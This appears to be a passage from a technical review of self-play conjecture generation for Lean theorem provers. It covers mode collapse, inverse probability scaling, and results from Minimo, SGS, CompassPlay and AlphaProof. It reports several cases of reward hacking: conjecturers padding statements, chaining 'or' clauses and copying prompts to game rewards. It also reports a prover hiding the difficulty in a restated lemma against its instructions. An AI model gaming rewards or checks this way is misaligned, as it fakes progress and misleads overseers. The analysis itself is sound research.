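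Conjectures do grow longer, as this predicts. Chen and Li note that Minimo's conjectures became longer and more complicated rather than deeper. When Bailey and colleagues rewarded their conjecturer by pass rate alone, it ended up writing mostly conjectures with long conclusions made of clauses joined by "or".

A difficulty reward therefore pushes the conjecturer away from templates whose difficulty is fixed, but away from adjustable ones only once the statements become too long to write or the prover can handle any length.

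### Collapse among equally rewarded outcomes

In the cases so far, one template has always earned more reward than the others, at least for a while. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that collapse is inevitable even when the outcomes earn the same reward.

Their model chooses among a fixed list of outcomes. It has an adjustable score for each one, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Training raises the expected reward by small, noise-free steps. If p(i) is the probability of outcome i, and its advantage a(i) is its reward minus the current average reward, the odds between two outcomes change at the rate

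d/dt log(p(i)/p(j)) = p(i)·a(i) − p(j)·a(j).

The factor p(i) appears because the model learns from an outcome only when it produces that outcome. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one gets the larger update, which makes it even more common.

The equation makes the probabilities of equally good outcomes drift apart only while the model also produces worse ones, so it does not show that collapse is inevitable. If every outcome earns the same reward, each reward equals the average, all advantages are zero and nothing changes. Suppose two good outcomes have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and the other 50% goes to a failure that earns nothing. When the failure's probability has fallen to 1%, the equation gives the good outcomes probabilities of about 82% and 17%. The drift slows as failures become rare. A KL penalty also changes the result, contrary to what Sinha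 and colleagues state, because the optimum under the penalty keeps the starting odds between equally rewarded outcomes.

A conjecturer in self-play is likely to keep drifting because it keeps producing conjectures that get no reward. Some are false, and others become too easy as the prover improves.

Real training adds sampling noise, and Lochab and colleagues tested its effect on a small artificial problem with three correct outputs. They used GRPO, a common method that compares each output's reward with the average of its group. Even when the correct outputs started out equally likely, one gained a lead by chance and came to dominate. Once an output becomes rare, training also has few chances to reinforce it. An output with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight.

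*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) reports a similar effect in Lean. They trained a prover with GRPO on about 9,600 theorems, giving every correct proof of a theorem the same reward. Training raised the probability of proofs that were already likely, but almost never raised that of the rarest correct ones. The trained prover did better than the original with a few attempts per theorem, but worse with hundreds.

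One remedy reduces the reward for a correct proof by up to a quarter if the model was already likely to generate it. During one pass through the training theorems, a prover trained with this reward solved 8,023 of them, compared with 7,860 for standard GRPO and 7,707 for the untrained model. The run also used a stronger KL penalty, so the new reward may not account for the whole gain. These results concern different proofs of a given theorem, so they are only indirect evidence about models that generate conjectures.

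Sinha and colleagues blame the objective, Lochab and colleagues blame sampling noise combined with an objective that doesn't reward variety, and He and colleagues suspect the optimiser. These explanations are compatible, because when the objective doesn't reward variety, small biases in the training method determine the outcome.

### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues propose to cancel the factor p(i) by dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome:

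scaled reward(i) = r(i) / p(i).

This method, called inverse probability scaling, holds p(i) in the denominator fixed during each update. In the idealised model, the probabilities then settle in proportion to the rewards. If the three templates above earned fixed rewards of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their shares would settle at 50%, 33% and 17%, whatever shares they started with.

In practice, the method estimates p(i) by counting. Suppose a group of eight conjectures contains six from template A and two from template B, and each earns 0.5. The estimated probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, so each A conjecture gets 0.67 and each B conjecture gets 2. Each template then receives 4 in total, whereas without scaling A would have received three times as much as B. A lower limit on the estimated probability prevents rare outcomes from getting very large rewards.

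Sinha and colleagues first tested the method on grids, where the program moves step by step and earns a reward that depends on where it stops. In one test, two endpoints earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to the first and only seven to the second. Standard GRPO found both early in training and then went to the first nearly every time. With scaling, it kept visiting both at similar rates. The larger experiments gave these results:

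| Task | Measure | Standard method | With scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit observations | valid answers found | 16% | 44% |
| Block structures that fit a view from above | valid answers found | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean expressions that fit observations | valid answers found | 9.5% | 61% |
| Drug-like molecules | distinct good molecules | 5,695 | 7,371 |
| Drug-like molecules, restricted reactions | distinct good molecules | 1 | 1,478 |

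None of these tasks involves proving theorems, but the Boolean one comes closest to mathematics. In it, a language model writes expressions in two variables, using "and", "or" and "not", that agree with a partial table of inputs and outputs. The valid answers are few enough to list, and which expressions count as the same is fixed in advance by rules under which, for example, "x and y" matches "y and x".

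Conjectures have no such list. If each distinct text counts as a separate outcome, the eight conjectures in a group will almost always differ, so each gets an estimated probability of 1/8. Scaling then multiplies every reward by eight, which favours none of them. *MIPS* (Sandhu, Sinha and Liu, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the original paper, analyses this failure. On grids with up to 262,144 endpoints, scaling by counts worked worse as the grid grew, and larger groups only delayed the problem.

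Their alternative estimates an outcome's probability from a single path that leads to it, using a second model that learns how likely each path is given where it ends. On a grid with 1,024 endpoints, leaving out the second model and dividing by the path's probability alone raised the distance from the intended distribution from 0.003 to 0.57, where 0 is a perfect match.

For conjectures too, a language model can compute the probability of an exact text, but a template's probability is the sum over all the texts that instantiate it. Dividing the reward by the text's probability would favour unusual wording, even in conjectures that follow the dominant template.

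Counting templates across a batch of thousands of conjectures would avoid this, because templates repeat far more often than texts. This requires a rule for assigning conjectures to templates that aren't too broad. With such a rule, the correction should also work on templates whose difficulty can be adjusted. Using a larger exponent brings the pass rate back down but doesn't change the template, so the scaled reward would still fall as the template became more common. Neither paper tests template counting on a conjecturer.

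## How trained conjecturers have collapsed

During training, conjecturers have padded simple facts to make them longer, joined claims with "or", copied their prompts and produced trivial statements. In Dong and Ma's STP, the subject matter narrowed towards algebra, and Onda and colleagues point out that this kind of narrowing happened even though the prompts were diverse.

### Padding in Minimo

Minimo, which Poesia and colleagues published in 2024, starts with no mathematical knowledge. They trained a very small, randomly initialised model, with about 8.5 million parameters, separately on three sets of axioms: propositional logic, the arithmetic of natural numbers, and group theory. Each run had five rounds of 200 conjectures. A constraint on the model's output allowed only symbols that could continue a well-formed statement, so even the untrained model wrote syntactically valid conjectures.

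Minimo labels conjectures by difficulty instead of rewarding them. After each round, it ranks the proofs it has by how likely the current prover was to produce them. The least likely 10% count as hard, the most likely 50% as trivial and the rest as easy. The conjecturer trains on the labelled statements, and the system then prompts it to generate hard ones. A proof's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, so every extra step makes a statement count as harder. If the prover picks the right step half the time, a four-step proof has a probability of 1/16 and a nine-step proof 1/512.

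By this measure the conjectures did become harder in all three domains. In group theory, the average proof of a generated conjecture grew from 2.67 steps to 5 over the course of training, and the longest from 4 to 9. But the model most often found harder conjectures by making the statements longer and more complicated. Early ones included e = e, where e is the group's identity element, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. In the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was this one, for any element g with inverse g⁻¹:

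if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

Removing the superfluous factors of e from the conclusion leaves e on the left side and (g⁻¹)² on the right. The conclusion is therefore the assumption with four extra factors of e. Adding a fifth would make the proof longer, so this is an adjustable template of the kind that outlasts the others under a difficulty reward.

Poesia and colleagues blame the padding on Minimo's lack of a theorem library. Minimo can't reuse theorems it has already proved, so every proof starts from the axioms, and a proof without lemmas can be exponentially longer than one with them. Minimo can therefore prove shallow theorems with long statements, but usually not deep theorems with short ones.

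Training on these conjectures still improved the prover's performance on 35 theorems from Stephen Kleene's textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics* and ten levels of a game that teaches Lean, none of which it had trained on. Only the final version of the arithmetic prover proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction. The evidence that the conjectures narrowed is weaker. It consists of a general description and a few examples, without a count of the patterns among the 200 conjectures in a round.

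### Falling back to 0 = 0

Early in training, Minimo's prover proves only about 10–20% of a batch, or 20 to 40 conjectures. If the system learned only from those proved conjectures, the hardest tenth would give the conjecturer two to four examples of hard statements.

Hindsight relabelling lets Minimo learn from failed proof searches. While the prover searches for a proof of one statement, it derives others. Minimo treats such a statement as if it had been the goal and keeps the steps that led to it as its proof. For example, if the conjecturer proposes 2 + 1 = 0, which has no proof, the search may still derive 2 + 1 = 3 from the axioms. Minimo removes the irrelevant steps, drops statements it has seen before, and trains both the prover and the conjecturer on the rest. A single search can yield hundreds of new true statements.

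When Poesia and colleagues switched relabelling off, the conjectures that the prover could prove became easy and stayed easy in all three domains. In arithmetic, the share of conjectures proved rose sharply, but only because the conjecturer was generating mostly trivial statements with new combinations of unneeded assumptions. The most common conclusion of these statements was often 0 = 0.

The labels probably made this worse because they are relative to the batch. When every proved statement is trivial, the least trivial tenth is still labeled hard, so the conjecturer learns to associate "hard" with statements like 0 = 0 under an unusual set of assumptions.

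With relabelling, the share of arithmetic conjectures that the prover could prove held steady and then fell. But the unproved conjectures seemed to produce useful training data, judging by the results on the Lean game. A conjecturer can therefore be useful even when most of its statements remain unproved.

*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) combines relabelling with the library that Minimo lacked. Its agent works in propositional logic, starting with three axioms and one rule of inference. Any theorem it reaches during a search becomes a goal for later searches. It periodically discards theorems that are special cases of others, such as (A → B) → (A → B), which is an instance of A → A. It then turns each of the remaining theorems that it finds hardest to prove again into a single step that later proofs can use. The agent has discovered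 tens of thousands of theorems.

This doesn't settle whether a library would have stopped Minimo's padding, because the agent picks its goals evenly from theorems it has already reached and so has no conjecturer that gains from making statements harder. Discarding special cases would not remove padding. In the group theory example, it would replace (g⁻¹)² with an arbitrary element and keep all four extra factors of e.

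### A conjecturer with a target and a Guide

The most detailed evidence comes from SGS, which Bailey and colleagues ran for about 200 rounds in their April 2026 study. In every round, the prover made eight attempts at each of the 3,323 target Lean statements mentioned earlier. The prover, the conjecturer and a third model, the Guide, all started as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a prover with 7 billion parameters.

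In each round the conjecturer receives one prompt for every target the prover has not yet solved. The prompt contains the target and an instruction to write a simpler lemma or related theorem that would help to prove it. Copying the target would rarely earn a reward, because the prover has failed to prove it every time so far.

The Guide then reads the target and the conjecture and gives three marks:

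- relevance, from 0 (unrelated and trivial, or a copy of the target) to 5 (very useful for proving it)
- redundancy, which is 1 if the conjecture has assumptions it doesn't need and 0 otherwise
- complexity of the conclusion, from 0 (a single clear claim) to 4 (three or more largely unrelated claims joined by "or", or deeply nested logic).

If the complexity is 3 or 4, the Guide's score is zero. Otherwise it is

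relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 8. The conjecturer's reward is this score multiplied by the difficulty reward, and the system rescales the results so that they run from 0 to 1 within each batch.

For example, the Guide gives a conjecture with a pass rate of 2/8, relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundant assumptions a score of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Multiplying that by its difficulty, 0.75, gives a reward of 4.5 before rescaling. Another conjecture, which joins three unrelated claims with "or" and has a pass rate of 1/8, has a higher difficulty of 0.875, but the Guide gives it a score of zero, so its reward before rescaling is also zero.

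Bailey and colleagues compared the full system with versions missing some of its parts. To estimate the share of targets each run would eventually solve, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the share solved so far and used the level where the curve flattens.

| Run | Unsolved target in the prompt | Conjecturer trained | Guide | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | yes | yes | yes | fitted final solve rate 67.1% |
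| No Guide | yes | yes | no | fitted final solve rate 65.5% |
| Frozen conjecturer | yes | no | no | below both runs above, but better than no conjecturer |
| No target in the prompt | no | yes | no | no better than no conjecturer |
| No conjecturer | – | – | – | 1,977 targets solved after about 4 million attempts |

The full system's fitted final rate was 7% higher than that of reinforcement learning without a conjecturer. After 6.3 million attempts, its 7-billion-parameter prover had solved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solves with four attempts at each. It also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that the run without a conjecturer never reached, although it took 8 million attempts and the other run had only 4 million.

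### Conclusions joined by "or"

Without the Guide, the conjecturer trained on the difficulty reward alone. After about four million attempts, it began to write many more statements that the prover could solve, and their conclusions became long strings of alternatives joined by "or". Fewer than 10% of the targets have an "or" in their conclusion, but the share among the conjectures rose to over 80% according to the chart's caption, or near 100% according to the text. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets. With the Guide, both the share and the average length stayed close to the targets' own.

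One target in the study involves the lengths of sides. In round 195, the conjecturer with the Guide wrote a version that assumes an order among the sides, which is a sensible first case in proving the target. The conjecturer without the Guide wrote a convoluted statement full of alternatives for the same target.

Bailey and colleagues report that "or" came to dominate the conjectures but don't analyse why. A likely reason is that a false conjecture earns no reward, and a chain of claims joined by "or" is true if any one of them is. Suppose each claim has a 20% chance of being provable, independently of the others. A chain of four then contains at least one provable claim 59% of the time.

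The prover usually has to choose which claim to prove. If one of the four is provable and the prover picks at random, it succeeds in a quarter of its attempts, which is almost exactly the pass rate that earns the conjecturer the most reward on average. The provable claim can be trivial, because the difficulty lies in finding it. As the prover gets better at finding it, the conjecturer can add more false claims to make the search harder.

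These conjectures collapsed in form. Their subjects may still have varied, since each conjecture answers a different target, but the measurements cover only the length of conclusions and the use of "or". Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's rubric after a long trial run in which they read the generated statements, looked for flaws and told the Guide to mark them down. The rubric gives zero for the kind of conclusion that took over without the Guide. The low share of such conclusions in the full system therefore shows only that the Guide enforces its rubric over a long run, and a pattern missing from the rubric might still get through.

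### Conjecturers without targets or training

Removing the target from the prompt did more damage than removing the Guide. Every prompt in that version was the same request for an interesting theorem from a random area of mathematics. The conjecturer wrote plenty of statements that were hard for the prover but still solvable, and the prover trained on them, yet it solved no more targets than plain reinforcement learning did without a conjecturer. This version also had no Guide, so it differed from the "No Guide" run only in its prompts. Nearly all of the "No Guide" run's advantage over plain reinforcement learning must therefore come from the targets in its prompts.

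With a single prompt, the conjecturer also loses the variety that different prompts provide. Bailey and colleagues describe this output as degenerate, but even varied theorems from random areas might have helped little with these targets, most of which derive from school and competition problems. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the harm came from collapse and how much from irrelevance to the targets.

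The frozen conjecturer saw the targets but never trained, so its style could not degenerate. Instead, the prover caught up with it, until the system was doing little more than reinforcement learning on the targets. This version had no Guide, but that makes no difference because the Guide affects only the conjecturer's training. Bailey and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which also uses a fixed model to write variations on a problem, as the precedent for this version.

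For the last 300 targets that the full system solved, the conjectures written for a target were more often suitable for training as the prover came closer to solving it. This suggests that good conjectures help by serving as stepping stones to the target. But the same pattern would appear if the prover were simply getting better at that kind of problem and so could prove both the target and its easier relatives.

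### What the collapse cost

The fitted final rates with and without the Guide differ by 1.6 percentage points, or about 53 of the 3,323 targets. Bailey and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times on random halves of the data from the main run, and the final rate varied with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. They advise caution about differences smaller than that. But if both rates have an error of 1.1 points and the errors are independent, the difference between them has an error of 1.1 × √2, or about 1.6 points, which is as large as the gap itself. This accounts only for the choice of data points within a run, and a second run with different random samples could differ by more.

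The measured solve rates are better evidence than the fitted ones. The full system was ahead of the version without the Guide throughout training, but the rates count every target solved so far, so an early lead tends to persist. An early lead also makes it harder to estimate how much the collapse lowered the solve rate. If the full system was already ahead before the statements from the conjecturer trained without the Guide degenerated, some of its lead has another cause, such as the Guide's preference for relevant lemmas.

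The collapsing conjecturer also did better than the frozen one, even though most of its output ended up as strings of "or", perhaps because it had already produced useful statements over millions of attempts. The collapse greatly changed what the conjecturer wrote but only mildly affected what the prover could do, at least for these targets and this length of run. The clearest harm was wasted training, since the prover had far more solvable conjectures to train on than in the full system but solved fewer targets.

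Collapse may matter more in longer runs. It began only after about four million attempts, and Bailey and colleagues say they noticed it because they trained for longer than earlier studies had. Run length also affected their comparison with STP, which SGS overtook only after about a million attempts.

### When the prover loses its variety

The conjecturer can also stop learning because of a change in the prover. In one version of SGS, Bailey and colleagues trained the prover with CISPO, a relative of GRPO. If v is 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for a rejected one, an attempt's weight in training, relative to the other attempts at the same statement, is

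(v − average v) / (standard deviation of v).

This is the method mentioned earlier that made the prover write nearly the same proof each time it attempted a statement.

A difficulty reward depends on the prover's attempts at a conjecture differing from each other. Suppose two provers each make eight attempts per conjecture and succeed in half of all their attempts. The first has an even chance on every attempt at every conjecture, so all eight attempts at a conjecture have the same outcome less than 1% of the time, and the average reward is about 0.5. The second repeats one proof eight times for each conjecture, so every pass rate is 0/8 or 8/8. Both get zero reward, so the conjecturer receives nothing whatever conjectures it writes.

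The prover doesn't learn from such conjectures either, because every weight in the formula is zero when all eight attempts have the same outcome. This probably explains why SGS with CISPO ended with essentially the same solve rate as CISPO without a conjecturer, although even a frozen conjecturer had helped the prover in the other experiments.

In those experiments, the prover trained on all accepted proofs of statements with a pass rate of at most 1/2, and its output stayed varied throughout the run. When it trained on the targets alone with the same method, its output slowly became less varied. Fresh conjectures therefore seem to help keep the prover's attempts varied, which in turn lets the conjecturer keep earning reward. Bailey and colleagues suggest that CISPO could also work if combined with a bonus for variety or a KL penalty.

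### Copies of the prompt

*CompassPlay* shows how a change of reward can produce a cruder collapse. It uses the same 3,323 targets and the same 7-billion-parameter starting model, but the conjecturer's prompt contains a target that the prover has already solved. The reward is based on an estimate of how useful a conjecture would be for training, instead of on its difficulty. The system computes the gradient for the conjecture's proof, which is the direction in which training on that proof would move the prover's parameters, and does the same for the proof of the target in the prompt. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

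A conjecturer rewarded for matching the direction of a theorem's proof can do so most reliably by restating the theorem. By round 39, 77.5% of the conjectures eligible for reward were identical to the theorem in their prompt apart from names and spacing, compared with 0.27% under a difficulty reward in the same setup. A looser measure counts a conjecture as a copy if more than 80% of the symbols that occur in either the conjecture or the prompt's theorem occur in both. By that measure, 96% of the eligible conjectures in round 75 were copies.

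Here too the effect on the prover was small. Averaged over rounds 15 to 115, the copying version had solved about three more targets than the version with the difficulty reward. A version with the same reward plus a penalty for resembling the prompt had solved about 14 more than the difficulty-reward version. Copying therefore reduced the number solved by about ten out of 3,323, and with one run per method even that difference could be chance. Either practising on old theorems did not hurt the prover much, or the new theorems written for the difficulty reward were of little use to it.

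Most eligible conjectures in this experiment were copies, but of many different theorems, so a test that compared the conjectures only with each other could have found them quite varied. By contrast, the strings of "or" closely resemble each other but look nothing like the targets in their prompts.

### Repetition without a reward

Models repeat themselves even without being trained to write conjectures. Chuharski, Collins and Meringolo (2024), in *Mining Math Conjectures from LLMs*, asked three general-purpose models for conjectures about the solubilizer, a little-studied object in group theory. The solubilizer of an element x in a finite group is the set of all elements y such that x and y together generate a soluble group, roughly one built up from commutative pieces. A program searched for counterexamples, and the prompt then listed the disproved conjectures so that the model could avoid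 them, but the models' parameters never changed.

| Model | Outputs | Distinct conjectures | Share distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 249 | 94 | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 258 | 89 | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 250 | 237 | 95% |
| Total | 757 | 420 | 55% |

Some later accounts give a different total for this study. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (Das, 2026) reports 792 conjectures, of which about 420 were unique, "(55.48%)". The 792 appears to be a mistake, because 420 is 53.0% of 792 but 55.48% of 757, which is the original total and the sum of the three models' outputs.

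Two of the three models repeated themselves in more than 60% of their outputs, while the third did so in about 5%. Part of this difference may arise because Chuharski and colleagues sampled from Gemini with considerably more randomness than from the others. In a small additional test, OpenAI's o1-preview produced 51 conjectures without a repeat. The small sample probably doesn't fully explain the lack of repeats. If GPT-4o had drawn at random from a fixed pool of equally likely conjectures, its 94 distinct results in 249 outputs would suggest a pool of about 103, and 51 draws from that pool would give only about 40 distinct conjectures.

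These models had no reward to exploit, so a high rate of repetition in a trained conjecturer does not by itself show that training caused it. Showing that requires a comparison over the course of training or with a different reward. The studies of SGS and *CompassPlay* both include such a comparison.

The count of distinct conjectures also doesn't reveal repeated templates. In separate conjectures, GPT-4o proposed that the solubilizer's size could not equal or could not exceed various numbers. The list of these numbers has 20 entries, from 2 to 126. If each entry stands for one conjecture, a single template accounts for about a fifth of the model's 94 distinct conjectures. Gemini produced hardly any exact repeats, but for a period most of its conjectures had the same structure and differed only in a phrase at the end.

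In one pair of conjectures from Claude, the first is that, under certain conditions, some prime p has a particular property. The second repeats it word for word and adds that p has another property. Chuharski and colleagues count these as two different ideas. But the second implies the first, so a proof of the second would make the first redundant, though a counterexample to the second might not disprove the first.

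## When many close variants are useful

Textbooks that prove √2 irrational often ask the reader to do the same for √3. The exercise is useful because the usual proof for √2 relies on the fact that a number is even if its square is even, and the reader has to notice that a number is likewise a multiple of 3 if its square is. The proof for √5 repeats that argument, and by √7 the reader has almost nothing left to learn. A filter that compares only wording would treat √3 and √7 alike, because each statement differs from the original by one symbol.

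Some systems deliberately produce close variants like these to help a prover solve one hard problem. The statements alone can look like collapse, because thousands of them share a few templates. Distinguishing deliberate variation from collapse requires checking how training on the variants affects the prover.

### Easier relatives of a hard theorem

Suppose the proof of a hard theorem needs three unusual steps, and the prover finds each independently with probability 1/100. It succeeds about once in a million attempts, which is too rare to learn from. It can prove a variant that needs only one of the steps about once in a hundred attempts, which is often enough to train on. If practice on three kinds of variant, one for each step, raises the chance of finding each step to 1/2, the pass rate on the original theorem becomes 1/8. This assumes that the steps can be practised separately and that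 the prover can then combine them, and neither is guaranteed.

Rute (2024) argues in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, that independent attempts at a theorem waste effort because they share nothing, so each one can get stuck on the same kind of goal. Even within a single search, one branch doesn't benefit from what another has found. Training between attempts lets later attempts use what worked in earlier ones.

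Variants matter more for proofs than for problems with a graded score. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), for example, focuses on problems with continuous rewards, where a slightly better answer gets a slightly higher reward. A proof assistant only accepts or rejects a proof, so intermediate successes have to come from proving easier statements. *Seed-Prover* (2025) uses such statements in ordinary training. When a problem is too hard to prove in one pass, a model writes easier variants and adds them to the training set.

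The variants have to be easier than the target problem. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, examined failed attempts by AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that tries to prove open problems in Lean. The system often moved the whole difficulty into an unproved helper lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, even when its instructions forbade this. Such a lemma would be worthless as a training conjecture because its pass rate would be zero, like the target's.

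### AlphaProof's training on a single problem

The best-known use of variants is in AlphaProof, the prover that Google DeepMind entered in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). For the most difficult problems, AlphaProof generates millions of variants and trains on them while still trying to solve the original. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls this method test-time reinforcement learning.

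1. A language model writes variants of the target. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) lists simplified and generalised versions, analogues about other mathematical structures, and small changes that a program makes to the assumptions. Rute passes on examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, such as restricting a problem to even numbers, to rational numbers or to numbers below some limit.
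2. A copy of the fully trained prover attempts the target and its variants. It uses tree search, which tries several tactics at each step and spends most of its effort on the promising ones.
3. The prover trains on the proofs it finds and tries again, until it proves the target or runs out of computing time.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* gives removing a condition as an example of simplification, but this makes a theorem stronger, and often false. False statements can still be useful to AlphaProof because it also looks for disproofs and can learn from them.

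The settings that Hubert and colleagues list show how concentrated this training is. The first search on a statement uses 125 simulations (passes through the search tree), and the number doubles after each failure, reaching 4,000 after five. In AlphaProof's main training, the number starts at 250 and grows by 17% per failure, reaching only about 550 after five. Test-time training draws a quarter of its data from human-written Mathlib proofs and the main training run, probably to stop the specialised prover from losing its general skills.

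At the IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof trained on variants during the contest, and some solutions took up to three days.

The solve rates on two larger collections, one of IMO problems and one from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, give a better idea of what the method adds. A TPU-day is one TPU, Google's AI chip, running for a day.

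| Subject | Search, 2 TPU-minutes | Search, 12 TPU-hours | With variants, 50 TPU-days | With variants, 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| IMO combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| IMO number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
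| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |

The rates with variants are higher in every subject except Putnam geometry. But the smaller of the two runs with variants used 100 times as much computing time as the longer search, so some of the improvement would probably have come from searching for longer, even without variants.

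One rough correction is to compare the gain per tenfold increase in computing time. In IMO algebra, going from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours of search added about 3 percentage points per tenfold increase, and going from there to 50 TPU-days with variants added about 7. By this measure, variants gained more than search in five of the eight subjects. The clearest case is linear algebra, where 360 times as much search hardly changed the solve rate, and training on variants then raised it in two steps. The linear algebra numbers are small, though, as the percentages would fit a set of 18 problems, of which the system solved three, then five, then seven.

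*Aristotle*, another prover built for olympiad problems, allows a comparison closer to equal effort. Between rounds of attempts, it retrains on its own searches for proofs of the main problem and of lemmas it has generated. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that this solved difficult problems that the version without retraining missed with the same search budget, though the retraining itself takes extra compute. Since lemmas are meant to be parts of a proof rather than variants of the problem, the result supports practising on related problems in general.

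A prover can also pass information between attempts without retraining. In the simplest version of AlphaProof Nexus, a general-purpose language model writes Lean code, reads the error messages and, after a failed session, leaves a note for the next session on what it has learned. The full system had solved nine of 353 Erdős problems, and Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the simplest version solved all nine as well. AlphaProof's tree search on its own solved none of the nine. They did not run AlphaProof with test-time training, so the result doesn't show that variants are unnecessary, but a prover with a strong enough general model may need them less often.

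### Practice on 192 topology conjectures

A training experiment by Onda and colleagues had a much less impressive outcome. They used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on 192 conjectures about interiors and closures, all generated from one seed file. After ten passes, they added 121 conjectures about semi-open sets and trained for another 24 passes. At each stage they tested the prover on the original 192 conjectures and on 14 held-out conjectures about alpha-open sets and related concepts, with 128 attempts per conjecture.

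| Stage | Accepted proofs, training set (of 24,576) | Solved, training set (of 192) | Accepted proofs, related set (of 1,792) | Solved, related set (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2,285 | 47 | 466 | 9 |
| 1 pass | 2,306 | 48 | 443 | 9 |
| 10 passes | 3,657 | 49 | 454 | 8 |
| 34 passes | 5,307 | 50 | 536 | 9 |

Accepted proofs more than doubled, while the number of solved conjectures rose from 47 to 50. The prover became more reliable on statements it could already prove, but the set of statements it could prove barely grew. About 38% of its attempts succeeded on the 47 conjectures it solved at the start, compared with 83% on the 50 it solved at the end.

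GRPO makes this outcome likely, because the prover learns nothing from a conjecture on which every attempt fails. It could learn to prove the 145 conjectures unsolved at the start only by practicing on the others. AlphaProof generates easier versions of its targets, but nobody did this for the 145. Some of them are also likely to be false, because Onda and colleagues did not filter the set for truth. If most are false, there were few left that the prover could have learned to prove.

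Proving individual lemmas more reliably can also help a prover complete longer proofs. Suppose a theorem needs five lemmas, each about as hard for the prover as the conjectures it had solved. If its success rate per lemma is 38%, it proves all five in 0.8% of attempts, and raising that rate to 83% increases this to 39%. The experiment included no theorem of this kind, so it could not have detected the benefit that AlphaProof's method depends on.

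The 14 related conjectures are too few to show that reach stayed the same. Five were unsolved at the start. Even if all five were true and training had given each a 45% chance of becoming solvable, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no change. A count of solved conjectures would also miss most improvements at low pass rates. If training raises the pass rate on a conjecture from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance of solving it within 128 attempts rises only from about 1% to 12%.

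Chance variation between attempts would rarely produce a rise as large as the one from 466 to 536 accepted proofs. The rise appeared only after the semi-open conjectures were added to the training set, which suggests that training on one kind of set helped with another. But the last stage also included 24 more passes, and there was only one training run, so the cause is uncertain.

### Testing on held-out templates

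These results suggest a working criterion, that a variant is useful as long as training on it raises the prover's success on statements outside the variant's own template. For example, practice on proving √3 and √5 irrational is useful if it helps the prover show that the cube root of 2 is irrational, but not if it only makes the prover quicker at √13.

The general theorem behind a family of variants counts as outside their template. Substituting 1, 2 or 3 for n in a statement never produces the claim "for every n", whose proof may need induction. Special cases that help the prover reach the general theorem are therefore useful, even though proving it would make them all redundant.

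The alpha-open conjectures don't clearly meet the criterion. Some of them may share templates with the semi-open conjectures, as the two theorems about unions do, so part of the 70 extra proofs may come from inside templates that the prover had practised. A cleaner test would hold out whole templates:

1. Sort a large pool of provable statements into templates with a fixed rule, and set some templates aside entirely.
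2. Remove any held-out statement that the prover can prove quickly by citing a training statement. Otherwise a rule that splits templates too finely would leave near-copies on both sides.
3. Train copies of the same prover on increasing numbers of variants from one template. Train a control on equally many statements from a mix of templates, with the same computing time.
4. Measure each copy on unseen variants of the practised template and on the held-out templates, recording both pass rates and the number of statements solved. Repeat with different random seeds.

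Suppose that training on 100 variants of a template raises the pass rate from 20% to 45% on unseen variants of that template, and from 10% to 14% on held-out templates. Training on 10,000 variants raises the first rate to 85% but leaves the second at 14%. The first 100 variants were useful, but the other 9,900 only improved performance on the template itself. If the control, trained on a mixed set, reaches 18% on held-out templates, even the first 100 were not the best use of training time. The held-out set also has to be large, because a gain of five percentage points is less than one statement in a set of 14, but 25 statements in a set of 500.

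The closest existing result is from searching for programs rather than proofs. *ThetaEvolve* trains a language model to improve its solutions to one open problem, such as packing circles. Across two models and four problems, the trained models made faster progress than untrained ones, both on the problem they were trained on and on unseen problems. Solutions to these problems get numerical scores, so the result may not carry over to proofs, which either pass or fail.

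Delayed benefits are hard to detect with any such test. Practice on template A may not help with the target directly but may make template B provable, and practice on B may then help. A test right after practice on A would show no gain, so a designer would discard A. The designer could instead repeat the whole run without A and compare the final results, but this requires a full training run per template and still undervalues A if another template can take its place.

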